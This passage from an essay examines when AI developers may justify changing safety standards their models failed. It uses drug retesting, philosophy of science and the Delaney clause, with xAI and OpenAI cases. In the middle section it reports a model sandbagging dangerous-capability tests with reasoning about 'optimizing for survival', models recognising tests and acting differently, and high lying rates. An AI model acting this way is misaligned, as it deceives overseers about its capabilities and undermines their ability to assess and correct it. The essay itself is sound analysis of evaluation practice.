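Nor may it average the failure away. Suppose a batch tests at 86%, and two retests give 93% and 97%. The average is 92%, which is within the specification, but it conceals the fact that one measurement was well outside. The same trick would have worked on xAI's Grok 4 Fast, whose dishonesty rate was 47% with reasoning on and 63% with reasoning off. If nine in ten requests came from people who had reasoning on, the weighted average would be 48.6%, just inside xAI's limit. The other tenth would still come from people using a model that had failed. (xAI reported the two figures separately.)

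Retests are limited because each one gives a bad batch another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a bad batch has a 10% chance of passing any one test, and the tests are independent. The chance that it fails seven times in a row is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so the chance that it passes at least once is about 52%.

| Retests allowed | Chance that a bad batch passes at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
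| 7 | 52% |
| 20 | 88% |

A company that stops at the first passing result will therefore release about half of its bad batches if it allows up to seven retests. But the same seven retests can be strong evidence if the company decides in advance to do all of them and to require at least six passes. It would then release a bad batch only about six times in a million, and would release a good batch that passes each test 95% of the time 96% of the time.

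The FDA's guidance describes a case in which a company might reasonably release a batch without finding the cause of a failure. The first test gives 89.5%, below the limit of 90%, and seven retests all give about 99%. The company finds nothing wrong in production, the process has a good history, and other tests of the batch agree with the retests. The company may then conclude that the first result was unrepresentative. The failing result stays in the records, and whoever decides on the release must consider it.

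AI developers have even more ways to get a lucky pass. They can repeat the test or change the instructions, the settings or the grader, and outsiders may never learn how many combinations they tried. They can also find real laboratory errors. xAI disclosed in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that its earlier cards had reported results on harmful requests from the English prompts only, although the test covers six languages. Drug regulators would call this an assignable cause, and xAI deserves credit for disclosing an error that cast doubt on passes. A drug maker that found such an error would also have to check the other batches it might have affected, but the card contains no corrected results for the older models.

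### xAI's honesty limit

xAI excused Grok Code Fast 1's dishonesty rate of 71.9% on the grounds that the model was meant for coding. In the framework it had published six days earlier, xAI included no exception to the 50% limit for coding models or for weak ones, and the model's card did not mention the limit.

The Information reported that xAI had broken its own policy, and quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, as saying that the company was "trying to do so quietly". Brittney Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, another watchdog, disputes xAI's reason. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the risk of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it acts as an agent than when it chats. A coding agent can change files and run commands, so a false report about what it has done could do real damage.

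A stronger version of xAI's argument is that the test conditions differed from the model's main use. xAI ran MASK through a plain interface, without the kind of program that lets a coding model read files and run commands, and the model might have been more honest in its usual setting. xAI could have checked this by running the questions inside such a program, as it did with its tests of dangerous capabilities. It could also have tested whether the model claims that its code works when it doesn't. The card contains neither result, so xAI excluded the failure by arguing that coding is different, without turning that argument into a prediction that could fail.

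xAI also had a chance to turn the excuse into a rule. When xAI (2025) reissued its framework on 30 December, it could have exempted coding models and defined what counts as one. It repeated the 50% limit and added no exemption. That makes "intended use" look like monster-barring, a reason that appeared when one model failed and that the company never applied as a general principle.

In the card, xAI also argues that Grok Code Fast 1 posed a low risk because it was less capable than Grok 4. There is some evidence for this, since the model solved 22.5% of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 43% for Grok 4, and a weak system that lies can probably do less harm than a strong one. This is a reason to release the model despite its failure, but it doesn't show that the model passed or that the test was wrong. xAI could have acknowledged that the model missed the limit and explained why it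 was making an exception, so that others could judge the exception.

Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, met the limit with a dishonesty rate of 49% with reasoning on and 46% with reasoning off. (The 49% is the share of questions on which the model lied, though Gallagher calls it an honesty rate.) Both figures were worse than Grok 4's 43%, although xAI wrote that honesty training had reduced Grok 4.1's lying. That could still be true if xAI was comparing the model with Grok 4.1 before the training, but the card doesn't give that figure. Grok 4.1 also passed only narrowly. On a test of 1,000 independent questions, a model that really lied half the time would score 49% or lower in more than a quarter of runs. A developer that attributes narrow failures to bad luck ought to be equally doubtful about a narrow pass.

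xAI dropped the limit in June 2026 and did not set another numerical threshold. xAI (2026) writes that the final decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". By Popper's standard this is a step backwards, because no particular score would now show that a model had failed, though there may be other reasons for the change.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which the company published under its newer name in August 2026, shows the effect. According to the card, the model scored below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, but the framework it cites contains no figures to compare with the scores. If the company has set thresholds internally, outsiders can't use them to check the statement. On the regraded version of MASK, the dishonesty rate rose from 0.67% for Grok 4.5 to 1.90% for Grok 4.6. Both rates are low,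 but without a limit it is unclear how large a rise would matter.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous rule

A developer can also set a failure aside by disputing what its own rule requires. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. That level requires safeguards before release, and OpenAI had introduced some against malicious users, including monitoring and restricted access to the riskiest abilities. The dispute was over whether OpenAI also had to document safeguards in case the model pursued harmful aims of its own.

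The rule is in OpenAI's table of abilities it is still learning to measure, beside the entry for long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI wrote that it will require a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capabilities "in any of the Tracked Categories", which include cybersecurity. The Midas Project concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex needed this report and that OpenAI had released the model without one.

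OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the report only for models that combine a High capability with long-range autonomy. According to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law With Its Own Risk Rating* (2026), OpenAI said its tests showed the model lacked such autonomy. Gallagher reports that two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the wording.

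OpenAI's reading has some support, but the framework also gives reason to doubt it. The sentence appears in the row for long-range autonomy, in a column headed "Potential response", so it could describe the response to a model that has shown that ability. The row about models that undermine their safeguards seems to work this way, because it refers to "the discovered capability and/or propensity", but the autonomy row has no such phrase. Elsewhere, the framework lists arguments that OpenAI could use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model, including that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. This suggests that a lack of autonomy was something to argue in the report, and so an odd reason for not writing one.

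Gallagher reports that OpenAI says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. If so, another problem with OpenAI's reading is that it adds a condition nobody can reliably show a model to have met. The available evidence was mixed. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that the model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, against eight for GPT-5.2-Codex, and describes this as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in another test of multi-stage attacks, run by the security company Irregular.

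OpenAI may well have written an ambiguous rule in good faith and intended the narrower meaning from the start. But a developer that chooses between two readings after seeing the result has the same advantage as a drug maker that chooses the number of retests after seeing the first few. OpenAI could have avoided this by following the stricter reading for this model and clarifying the rule for later ones. That would have required writing a report and perhaps caused some delay.

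### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It gives developers a new reason to set results aside, since the model may behave differently with real users. Some tests are easy to recognise, such as a MASK question in which the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

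Testers have some evidence of how often models suspect they are being tested. For its Grok 4.20 model card of April 2026, xAI used an automated program to put the model in detailed scenarios that tempted it to misbehave. xAI reports that the model voiced suspicion of a test 9% of the time, about the same as Grok 4 (10%) and Grok 4.1 (8%). These figures are minimums because, as xAI acknowledges, a model might recognise a test without writing about it.

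OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did worse than it could on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. This behaviour is known as sandbagging, and the model did it even when nothing in its instructions gave it a reason to. In some cases its written reasoning was about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities counts as reassuring, so a model that sandbags can pass when it should have failed.

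If a model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching, this mostly makes its passes less trustworthy, because its score will be better than its conduct with real users. A model that fails even though it has recognised the test is then more worrying, because it failed in the conditions where it behaves best.

Recognising that a scenario is artificial can also make a model look less honest than it is. A model that recognises the zoo question as make-believe may invent a mammoth to play along, yet might never lie to a real tourist. For this reason, xAI sensibly decided to stop counting obvious role-play as lying. But a model may also tell the truth because it has recognised an honesty test, and xAI describes no correction for those answers.

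Correcting only the failures can change the score substantially. Suppose a model lies in 400 of 1,000 answers, and 300 of the lies are obvious role-play. If the testers stop counting those 300 as lies, the dishonesty rate falls from 40% to 10%. Suppose the model also recognised the test in 200 of its 600 honest answers. If the testers exclude both groups, 100 lies remain among 500 answers, a rate of 20%. A developer that uses evaluation awareness to discount only failures would report 10%.

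Testers can check whether awareness of the test explains a failure by comparing runs in which the model shows signs of recognising the test with runs in which it doesn't. If the model lies in half of the first group and 1% of the second, the developer's excuse has some support, but if the rates are about equal, it has very little. The comparison is imperfect because in some runs in the second group the model will have recognised the test without saying so. Testers can reduce that problem by making the scenarios more realistic, which xAI says it has tried to do.

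OpenAI's framework has a cautious rule for sandbagging. If a model may be underperforming, OpenAI says it will either find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or assume "a conservative upper bound" on what the model can do. Doubt about the test therefore makes a reassuring score weaker evidence of safety. A similar rule for honesty would apply when a developer suspects that its model recognises the test. The developer would have to assume that the model lies more often to real users than it did to the testers, until a more realistic test shows otherwise.

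## What reasons justify changing a standard?

A standard can be wrong even when the test is sound and the system really failed it. But a developer would probably want to change a standard its own product had just failed even if the standard were right, so people have to judge the change by the reasons for it. Philosophers disagree about which reasons are good enough.

### Adjusting rules to cases

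You justify a logical argument by showing that it follows the rules of logic. In *The New Riddle of Induction* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that the rules themselves are justified by their agreement with the arguments people accept in practice. "A rule is amended if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept," he wrote, and people reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted that this looks circular but called the circle "a virtuous one". He thought that rules and inferences need no justification beyond their agreement with each other.

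When a general rule conflicts with judgements about particular cases, either may have to change. People commonly called whales fish, for example, but they came to accept a definition of "fish" that excludes whales because it is more useful. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls applied this method to morality. He used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state a person reaches after adjusting their principles and judgements about cases until the two agree.

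A safety team could work in the same way. Suppose its rule classifies an answer as harmful if it explains how a poisonous gas forms. That would include an answer warning a parent never to mix bleach with ammonia. The team is sure the warning does good, so it adds an exception for warnings. Later, a reviewer wants to excuse a recipe with exact quantities because the user claimed to be a chemistry teacher. Anyone can claim that, so the team keeps the rule and overrules the reviewer.

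The method treats every rule as open to correction, so a team can use it to revise a standard, but also to excuse almost any revision. The developer's five models, for example, gave harmful answers to between 3% and 6% of requests, against a limit of 1%. Its engineers are convinced that the latest model, which scored 3%, is safe. That conviction conflicts with the limit, and raising the limit to 5% would remove the conflict just as well as changing their minds about the model.

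Rawls's version of reflective equilibrium offers some protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that he wanted people to start only from "considered" judgements, made when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain or lose from the result. An engineer whose bonus depends on a release doesn't meet the last condition, but an outside chemist might. Rawls also treated firm convictions, such as opposition to religious intolerance, as "provisional fixed points", to be given up only for strong reasons. A safety team could keep a list of answers that nearly everyone agrees are dangerous, and distrust any new rule that allows them.

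Rawls distinguished between narrow and wide equilibrium. In a narrow equilibrium, people only make their initial judgements consistent. In a wide one, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant knowledge from other subjects. Norman Daniels, who developed the method further, added that this outside support must be partly independent of the judgements it supports. Suppose the developer defends a new 5% limit with the theory that harmful answers from a chatbot rarely help anyone. The theory adds nothing if the developer believes it only because its own model seems safe, but it does support the new limit if it is based on trials in which novices tried to follow such answers.

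In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) found some evidence that the method can work. They ran computer simulations of an agent that adjusts its commitments and a general theory to each other, and found that this can improve the commitments. But the simulated agent had no commercial interest in the result. The philosopher Catherine Elgin warned that beliefs may support each other only because of "a judicious disregard for contravening considerations", and a developer under pressure to release a model has a strong motive to disregard such considerations.

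### Changing one part while holding the others fixed

Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, considered aims as well as rules and cases. Sankey explains in *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism* (1996) that many philosophers had thought scientists settle disputes about facts by appealing to shared methods, and disputes about methods by appealing to shared aims. This left no way to settle disputes about aims. In *Science and Values* (1984), Laudan replaced this hierarchy with a network he called the "reticulated" model. In this model, aims still justify methods, and methods still justify theories, but what scientists learn about the world can also show that a method doesn't work or that an aim makes no sense. Scientists can revise any of the three while holding the others fixed.

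One of Laudan's examples is the retreat from strict induction. Eighteenth-century scientists widely credited Isaac Newton's success to the rule that scientists should generalise from observations and not speculate about things nobody could observe. *Scientific Revolutions* (Doppelt, 2006) recounts that this rule seemed to separate Newton's physics from the empty hypotheses of René Descartes's followers. But scientists also wanted to explain electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions, and their most successful theories relied on unobservable things. Georges-Louis Lesage likewise explained gravity by streams of invisible particles.

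These theories failed the Newtonian standard. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid applied the standard and concluded that the theories could not be genuine knowledge. Lesage kept his theory and defended a different standard, the method of hypothesis, in which a scientist supposes a hidden cause, works out what people should observe if it exists, and then checks whether they do. According to *Epistemic Values in Science* (Iranzo, 1995), John Herschel and William Whewell argued in the 19th century that the official aims of science no longer matched the theories scientists preferred. They openly supported theories about unobservable things.

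Theories could fail the new standard too, which is the best defence against the suspicion that the old one was lowered to let a favoured theory pass. Whewell wanted a hypothesis to explain kinds of facts other than those it was designed for. In 1818, Augustin Fresnel proposed a theory in which light consists of waves in an unseen ether. Siméon Poisson objected that the theory implied a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow, which seemed absurd. François Arago looked for the spot and found it. Physicists later gave up the ether, but they still test claims about unobservable things by their consequences.

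Such standards can become stricter or looser. Descartes's followers used hypotheses freely before Newton's success discredited the practice. Philosophers usually imagine instead that hypotheses gradually became more popular, according to *Changing Fortunes of the Method of Hypothesis*, a review of an earlier book by Laudan.

A safety standard has the same three parts: an aim, a method (the criterion and its test) and theories (beliefs about how models cause harm). Suppose a test counts the answers that name dangerous chemicals. Trials then show that beginners easily find the names elsewhere but get stuck when an experiment goes wrong. The developer should change the test to count help with failed experiments. The aim stays the same, and models that passed the old test may well fail the new one.

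When aims and theories clash, Laudan's model doesn't determine which to change. Iranzo points out that the clash shows only that something is wrong, since scientists could remove it by revising either. Reid and Lesage faced the same clash and made different revisions. A developer whose AI systems keep failing a safety standard therefore needs evidence that the part it wants to change is at fault, whether that is the system, the standard or the reading of the evidence.

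### Does anything have to stay fixed?

In 1988 the British philosopher John Worrall objected that Laudan's model "collapses into relativism". He argued that if no principle for judging theories stays fixed, people can say only that science has progressed by the standards they happen to accept now.

A safety standard could drift in the way that worried Worrall. Suppose a developer aims to prevent serious injuries and tests its models with questions about poisons and explosives. In the first year, it finds that its test predicts user complaints better than it predicts injuries, so it changes the aim to reducing complaints. In the second year, it finds that answers about poisons draw few complaints, so it drops those questions. In the third year, it raises the limit on harmful answers because complaints have fallen. The developer has a reason for each change and keeps part of the standard fixed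 while making it. But after three years, little of the original standard is left, and by the current standard all three changes look like progress.

Laudan replied that fixed standards don't answer relativism. Even if scientists had used the same rules since science began, a relativist could still ask, "What is their justification?" Laudan treats a rule of method as a claim that a certain method is a good way to achieve a certain aim, which evidence can support or refute. If one method has consistently achieved an aim and its rivals haven't, people should expect it to do better in future. They can therefore compare an old standard with a new one even if neither is permanent.

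Suppose ten models are in use, and criminals have done serious harm with three of them. The old test fails eight of the ten, including those three. A proposed new test fails only four, including the same three. Both tests catch every dangerous model, but the new one raises one false alarm instead of five, so on this small record it serves the same aim better. If it had caught only one of the three, the developer would have had good reason to prefer the old test. This kind of comparison is much less useful for catastrophes, because no developer can wait for several of them in order to learn which test predicts them best.

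Worrall answered that the demand for justification never ends, because evidence for one rule relies on another rule about evidence. In his view, people must eventually stop arguing and assert some basic principles. Sankey sides with Laudan. He grants that a sceptic can always ask for another reason, but thinks that in practice the dispute can stop at the rule of learning from past performance, because without it nobody could learn from experience. Laudan's position is closer to Worrall's than it first appears, since he also relies on one very general rule while the others change. In the three-year example, people could expose the drift by judging the third year's models against the first year's aim.

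Doppelt doubts that evidence about means and ends can settle every dispute over standards. In *The Naturalist Conception of Methodological Standards in Science* (1990), he argues that some standards are not just means to an aim, because they define what counts as evidence or proof. In his 2006 essay, he adds that scientists value several things, including accurate prediction, explanation and simplicity. Nobody can say which method works best until they decide which of these they want most, and evidence alone doesn't decide that.

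xAI's decision to stop counting obvious role-play as lying raises both issues. Research might show whether models that lie in role-play also deceive real users. It can't show whether a model that plays a liar on request is itself dishonest, because that depends partly on what people mean by honesty. Doppelt's view is that people defend or challenge such standards by how well they fit a wider body of judgements. This comes close to reflective equilibrium and is open to the same abuse.

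A new standard can also hide the loss of something the old one covered. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning released a substance called phlogiston, and they used it to explain why metals resemble each other more than their ores do. The new chemistry of Antoine Lavoisier and John Dalton explained changes in weight better but could not explain this resemblance. Doppelt, following the historian Thomas Kuhn, notes that chemists did not treat this as a defect. They answered such questions only in the 20th century. Likewise, an honesty test that leaves out role-play may be better overall but miss a model that tells real lies within a story, so a developer that adopts the test should also report what the test no longer measures.

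Aims need a defence as well. Cíntora (1999), in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, points out that if every aim were as good as any other, a creationist could make agreement with a literal reading of the Torah the aim of science and rule out modern geology. Laudan therefore requires aims to be achievable, consistent with each other, and compatible with much of a science's best past work. Cíntora objects that "seek false theories" meets the first two conditions, and that Laudan never says how much past work an aim must be compatible with. The third condition would still be useful for safety. "Score well on the published questions" is an achievable and consistent aim, but a model could meet it by memorising the answers, which any sensible standard has to treat as a clear failure.

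### How thermometers corrected the senses

The people who built the first thermometers had no thermometer to check them against. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes how they started with the sense of touch. They made simple instruments in which air or liquid expanded with heat, and trusted them because they mostly agreed with what people felt. After that, people could trust the instruments over touch when the two disagreed. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but the instrument gives a single reading.

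To put numbers on a thermometer's scale, people needed fixed points, such as the temperatures at which water freezes and boils. Using thermometers that relied on the boiling point, they discovered that it was less fixed than they had hoped. Jean-André De Luc found that water could get well above its usual boiling point before it boiled, and in 1777 a committee of the Royal Society recommended using the steam instead, because its temperature was steadier.

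Different liquids also gave different readings between the fixed points. Finding out which liquid expanded evenly as it got hotter required already knowing the true temperature. In the 1840s Victor Regnault avoided the problem by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities, so he preferred air.

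Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People adopt an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. The first standard can't be arbitrary, because people would have no reason to trust a new one that disagreed with it in most ordinary cases.

A change counts as an improvement if the new standard is better in ways that people can recognise without first agreeing on the right answer. It may be more precise or more consistent, cover a wider range, or fit better with other measurements. None of these is enough alone. A thermometer stuck at 20°C gives consistent readings, but they don't track the temperature. A wider range can also mislead. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured furnace temperatures by how much pieces of clay shrank in them, and he estimated that cast iron melts at nearly 18,000°F. The true figure is below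 3,000°F. His scale extended far beyond the temperatures he could check with an ordinary thermometer. Others discovered the error when several different methods gave much lower figures that roughly agreed.

AI testers could develop a grader in the same way. They might start with experts' verdicts on 1,000 answers and build an automatic grader that agrees with most of them. They would then investigate the disagreements, and might find that an expert missed instructions scattered through a long answer or marked the same answer differently on different days. That would give them a reason to trust the grader over the experts on similar answers. The grader would be a further improvement if it also predicted which answers novices could follow. Finding less harm than the experts do would not in itself be an improvement. Testers risk repeating Wedgwood's mistake if they check a grader on short answers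 and then apply it to a model that works alone for hours and produces more than any expert can read.

### How much risk is acceptable?

A better test doesn't settle how strict a developer should be. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this depends on how serious the mistakes would be. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. People should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk.

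This idea leads to a simple rule for releasing a model. Let B be the benefit of releasing the model if it is safe and L the loss from releasing it if it is unsafe, both compared with withholding it. Let p be the probability that it is unsafe. The expected benefit of release is (1 − p)B and the expected loss is pL, so release is worthwhile only if

(1 − p)B > pL.

Adding pB to both sides gives B > p(B + L), and therefore

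p < B/(B + L).

If the loss would be 99 times the benefit, the bar is 1/100, or 1%. If it would be 999 times the benefit, the bar is 0.1%. (This is a limit on the probability that the model is unsafe. The 1% limit in the earlier example was on the share of harmful answers.)

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is unsafe. Its test fails 95% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, and the developer can repeat the test with new, independent questions.

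| | Chance that the model is unsafe | Release if L = 99B (bar 1%)? | Release if L = 999B (bar 0.1%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 5% | No | No |
| After one pass | 0.3% | Yes | No |
| After one failure | 33% | No | No |
| After two failures | 83% | No | No |

Each failure raises p, but p doesn't appear in the formula for the bar, so failure alone is a reason to think worse of the model, not to move the bar. New knowledge about B or L is a reason to move it. If trials showed that the loss would be only a tenth of the first estimate, 9.9B instead of 99B, the bar should rise from 1% to about 9%, but the model in the table would still be too risky after one failure. If one of the failed answers revealed a way to cause harm that nobody had considered, L would be larger than the developer thought, and the bar should fall.

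A run of failures can affect the bar indirectly, because it may suggest that a safe version is far off, and a longer wait means losing more of the benefit of using the model. Suppose each year of use is worth 1 and the loss from an unsafe model would be 999. If a safe version is one year away, B is 1 and the bar is 0.1%. If it is ten years away, B is 10 and the bar is about 1%. The developer has to show separately that the wait will be long, and five quick attempts with the same training method would be weak evidence of that.

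The answer also depends on whose losses count. If the total loss would be 99B but the developer would bear only a tenth of it, the bar would be about 9% counting only the developer's losses and 1% counting everyone's. The rule weighs only average gains and losses, but many people would want a stricter bar when the loss could be irreversible.

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued against Rudner that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses. He pointed out that a batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and that no single level of proof suits both uses. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that the evidence for that figure is good enough.

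Jeffrey's proposal would still be useful for AI. If testers reported how likely a model is to be unsafe and other people weighed the consequences, a developer would find it harder to skew the estimate to justify a release. But whoever decides whether to release the model would still need a threshold.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas showed how hard it is to keep the two jobs separate. Several groups of pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were hard to classify. Counting the doubtful ones as cancer could lead to needless regulation, while not counting them could leave people exposed to a poison. Douglas argued that scientists have to consider these consequences when they classify the evidence, before they calculate a probability.

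Suppose experts grade 1,000 of a model's answers and find that eight are clearly harmful and 22 are borderline. The model's score is 0.8% if they count the borderline answers as harmless and 3% if they count them as harmful, so their choice determines whether the model meets a 1% limit. The developer should decide how to count borderline answers before it knows the score. Evidence that harmful answers do less damage than people feared might justify either more lenient grading or a higher limit, but the developer should not use it for both, because that would relax the standard twice for the same reason.

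### Where the accounts agree and conflict

Rawls, Laudan, Chang and Rudner would all want the reason for changing a standard to be independent of the failure. A developer can check for this by asking whether it would have made the same change if its model had passed. A change based on evidence from the novice trials would pass this check, but one based on a fifth failure in a row would not. Goodman's original method lacks this protection, because it requires only that rules and accepted cases agree. Adding Daniels's demand for independent support makes the method much safer.

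They also need something stable for judging the change, but they disagree about what it is and how long it must last. Worrall wants principles that never change. Laudan requires only that most things stay fixed while scientists revise one, and Rawls's fixed points are provisional. For Chang, the stable thing is the old standard, which people rely on until they have built something good enough to correct it. In the release rule, the formula stays the same while the numbers in it change.

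The release rule and Chang's account can lead to different advice. Suppose a developer has no better test than before but learns that an unsafe model would do ten times as much damage as expected. Under the release rule, the developer should tighten the standard at once. Chang's account doesn't require this, because it explains how people build better measurements, not how much risk they should take. A developer who applied Chang's patience to release decisions would wait too long to tighten the standard.

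The release rule and reflective equilibrium conflict most sharply over benefits. Suppose the possible loss, L, is 99 times the benefit, B. If B then doubles while L stays the same, the release rule raises the maximum permitted risk from 1% to about 2%. Someone who will never use the model could reasonably object to facing twice the risk because its customers find it more useful. Under the release rule, their objection can at most be added to L as another loss. In reflective equilibrium, people could treat it as a reason to change the rule itself, for example by setting a limit on risk that applies however much customers benefit.

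## Should a standard that nothing meets be given up?

One possible reason for changing a standard is that nobody can meet it. Larry Laudan's model lets scientists revise their aims as well as their methods and theories. He thought it irrational to pursue an aim if no action would promote it, or if people couldn't recognise when they had achieved it. Philosophers call this requirement realizability. Laudan called aims that fail it "utopian" and distinguished three kinds, which Cíntora sets out.

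An aim is demonstrably utopian if logic or the laws of nature rule it out. For example, a developer might require a model to explain everything a chemistry student needs to know but never state a fact that a poisoner could use. No model can comply, because chemistry students need to know some facts that a poisoner could use.

An aim is semantically utopian if its supporters can't say clearly what it means. Laudan's examples were simplicity and elegance in scientific theories. "The model must be beneficial" has the same fault until somebody explains who should benefit and how much.

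An aim is epistemically utopian if its meaning is clear but nobody can tell when they have achieved it. Laudan put truth in this group, because scientists might have a true theory without being able to know it. Making a model that nobody will ever trick into giving harmful help is a similar aim. No number of failed attempts to trick the model would show that the developer has achieved it, though one successful attempt would show that the developer has not.

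### Impossible aims that people can approach

Cíntora objects that Laudan confuses aims that people can't approach with aims that they can approach but never reach. He concedes that aims of the first kind may be irrational. But nobody expects perfect social justice, and people can still make a society more just. Abandoning a valuable aim because complete success is impossible would, he says, be "akin to a tantrum". He argues that Laudan's rule implies that a Soviet dissident who struggled for political freedom in the 1950s was irrational, and that the rule encourages mediocrity.

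Cíntora adds that people often don't know how far they could lower an ideal before it lost its value. For example, a developer that learns it can't get harmful answers down to zero still has to work out whether to accept 0.1% or 5%. He also points out that people can approach an unclear aim by removing obvious failures, as a safety team does when it fixes one fault after another. His argument from people's admiration for idealists such as Socrates and St Francis is less convincing. He admits it is somewhat weak, and people can admire an idealist without wanting an impossible rule for approving products.

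For safety, much of the disagreement goes away if we separate the aim from the criterion. A developer can always aim for zero harmful answers, and every reduction may protect somebody. A criterion is for deciding which systems may go on sale. Suppose the criterion is zero, and ten models give harmful answers to between 0.01% and 20% of requests. All ten fail, so the verdicts don't distinguish the best model from the worst. Cíntora's argument is a good reason to keep zero as an aim, but it justifies making zero a condition of release only if people are also willing to do without all ten models.

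Iranzo thinks that Laudan was right to reject aims that can be shown to be unachievable, but that this rule applies very narrowly. Few safety standards are impossible in that strict sense.

Philosophers also dispute whether Laudan could justify the rule, given his naturalism, the view that philosophers should study knowledge by the empirical methods of science. Harvey Siegel objected that evidence can show that an aim is unachievable but not that people ought to drop it. Freedman (2006) defends Laudan in *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism*. She argues that naturalists reject principles supposedly known without experience, but don't have to reject values. They can study which values guide scientists and adopt those, and scientists often criticise an aim as unachievable.

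One drawback of her defence is that if the rule comes from scientific practice, it may change when the practice does. Laudan himself denied that scientists always gave up aims because they were unachievable. Freedman thinks people can rationally work towards world peace or the end of all disease even if they will never get there. She accepts that, on her account, standards of rationality vary between communities, but argues that people who share standards can still tell good reasons from bad ones.

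If Freedman is right, a developer that shows its standard is unachievable still has to explain why the people at risk should accept a looser one, when they might prefer to have no system at all.

### Three meanings of "impossible"

A standard may be impossible to meet in principle, like the rule about chemistry students and poisoners. A developer needs a proof or an argument from well-established facts to show this, because a long run of failures could have many other causes. A developer that has such a proof or argument should rewrite the standard or give up the product, since waiting won't help.

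A standard may instead be impossible to meet with present methods, as Anthropic says of the highest level of security for its models. The best evidence of this would be that capable people had tried several different approaches and all had failed. If the developer temporarily adopts a looser limit, it should set a date to review it, because better methods would remove the reason for loosening it.

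The standard may instead be possible to meet but commercially costly. The developer whose models gave harmful answers to at least 3% of requests could meet its 1% limit with a model that refused everything, but not yet with one that people would pay for. That may be a good reason to reconsider the limit, but the developer has to do so through the release rule, which weighs a system's benefit against the harm it might do. Developers have a motive to call such a limit impossible, because that sounds better than saying it would cost them too much.

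People can meet many supposedly impossible safety standards by not using the product, but that means giving up its benefits. American food regulators had to deal with a standard like this for decades.

### The Delaney clause

In 1958 Congress passed a law requiring proof that food additives were safe. The FDA had allowed small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food, and Congressman James Delaney wanted the door to such substances "slammed shut and locked" (*Les v. Reilly*, a 1992 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court). Under his amendment, the Delaney clause, no additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals, however small the amount or large the benefit. Congress passed a nearly identical ban for colour additives in 1960.

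The clause had a scientific basis at the time. Arthur Flemming, the health secretary, told Congress that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen. He promised to ask Congress for more discretion if scientists found a way, according to *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a later D.C. Circuit ruling on colour additives.

In *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (1988), Merrill, a former chief counsel of the FDA, attributes the clause's problems to its drafters' assumption that few additives caused cancer and that those few were a serious threat. In 1957 a scientist at the National Cancer Institute had named only four direct additives, eight food colours and three classes of contaminants as possible carcinogens.

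Chemists then developed techniques more than a thousand times as sensitive to traces. Until about 1955, they had usually reported a pesticide residue below 0.05 parts per million as zero. When FDA researchers examined 120 foods in 1980–82, they found residues of 60 chemicals, 39 of them at levels that the methods of 1955 would probably have missed.

Toxicologists were also testing more substances. The National Cancer Institute tested about 200 chemicals over eight years and judged 60% of them carcinogenic, partly because testers chose chemicals they already suspected. Researchers found carcinogens in ordinary food too, including broiled meat and mouldy peanuts. Richard Doll and Richard Peto estimated that diet was linked to nearly a third of cancers, but that chemical additives accounted for no more than 1%.

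More substances failed mainly because measurement improved, although manufacturers also introduced many new additives in the 1960s. Suppose a food contained 0.01 parts per million of a carcinogenic additive in both 1955 and 1980. A laboratory would have reported none in 1955, so the food would have passed, but the same food would have failed in 1980. The law required zero throughout, but in practice "zero" meant an amount too small for instruments to detect, and that amount fell enormously without a vote in Congress.

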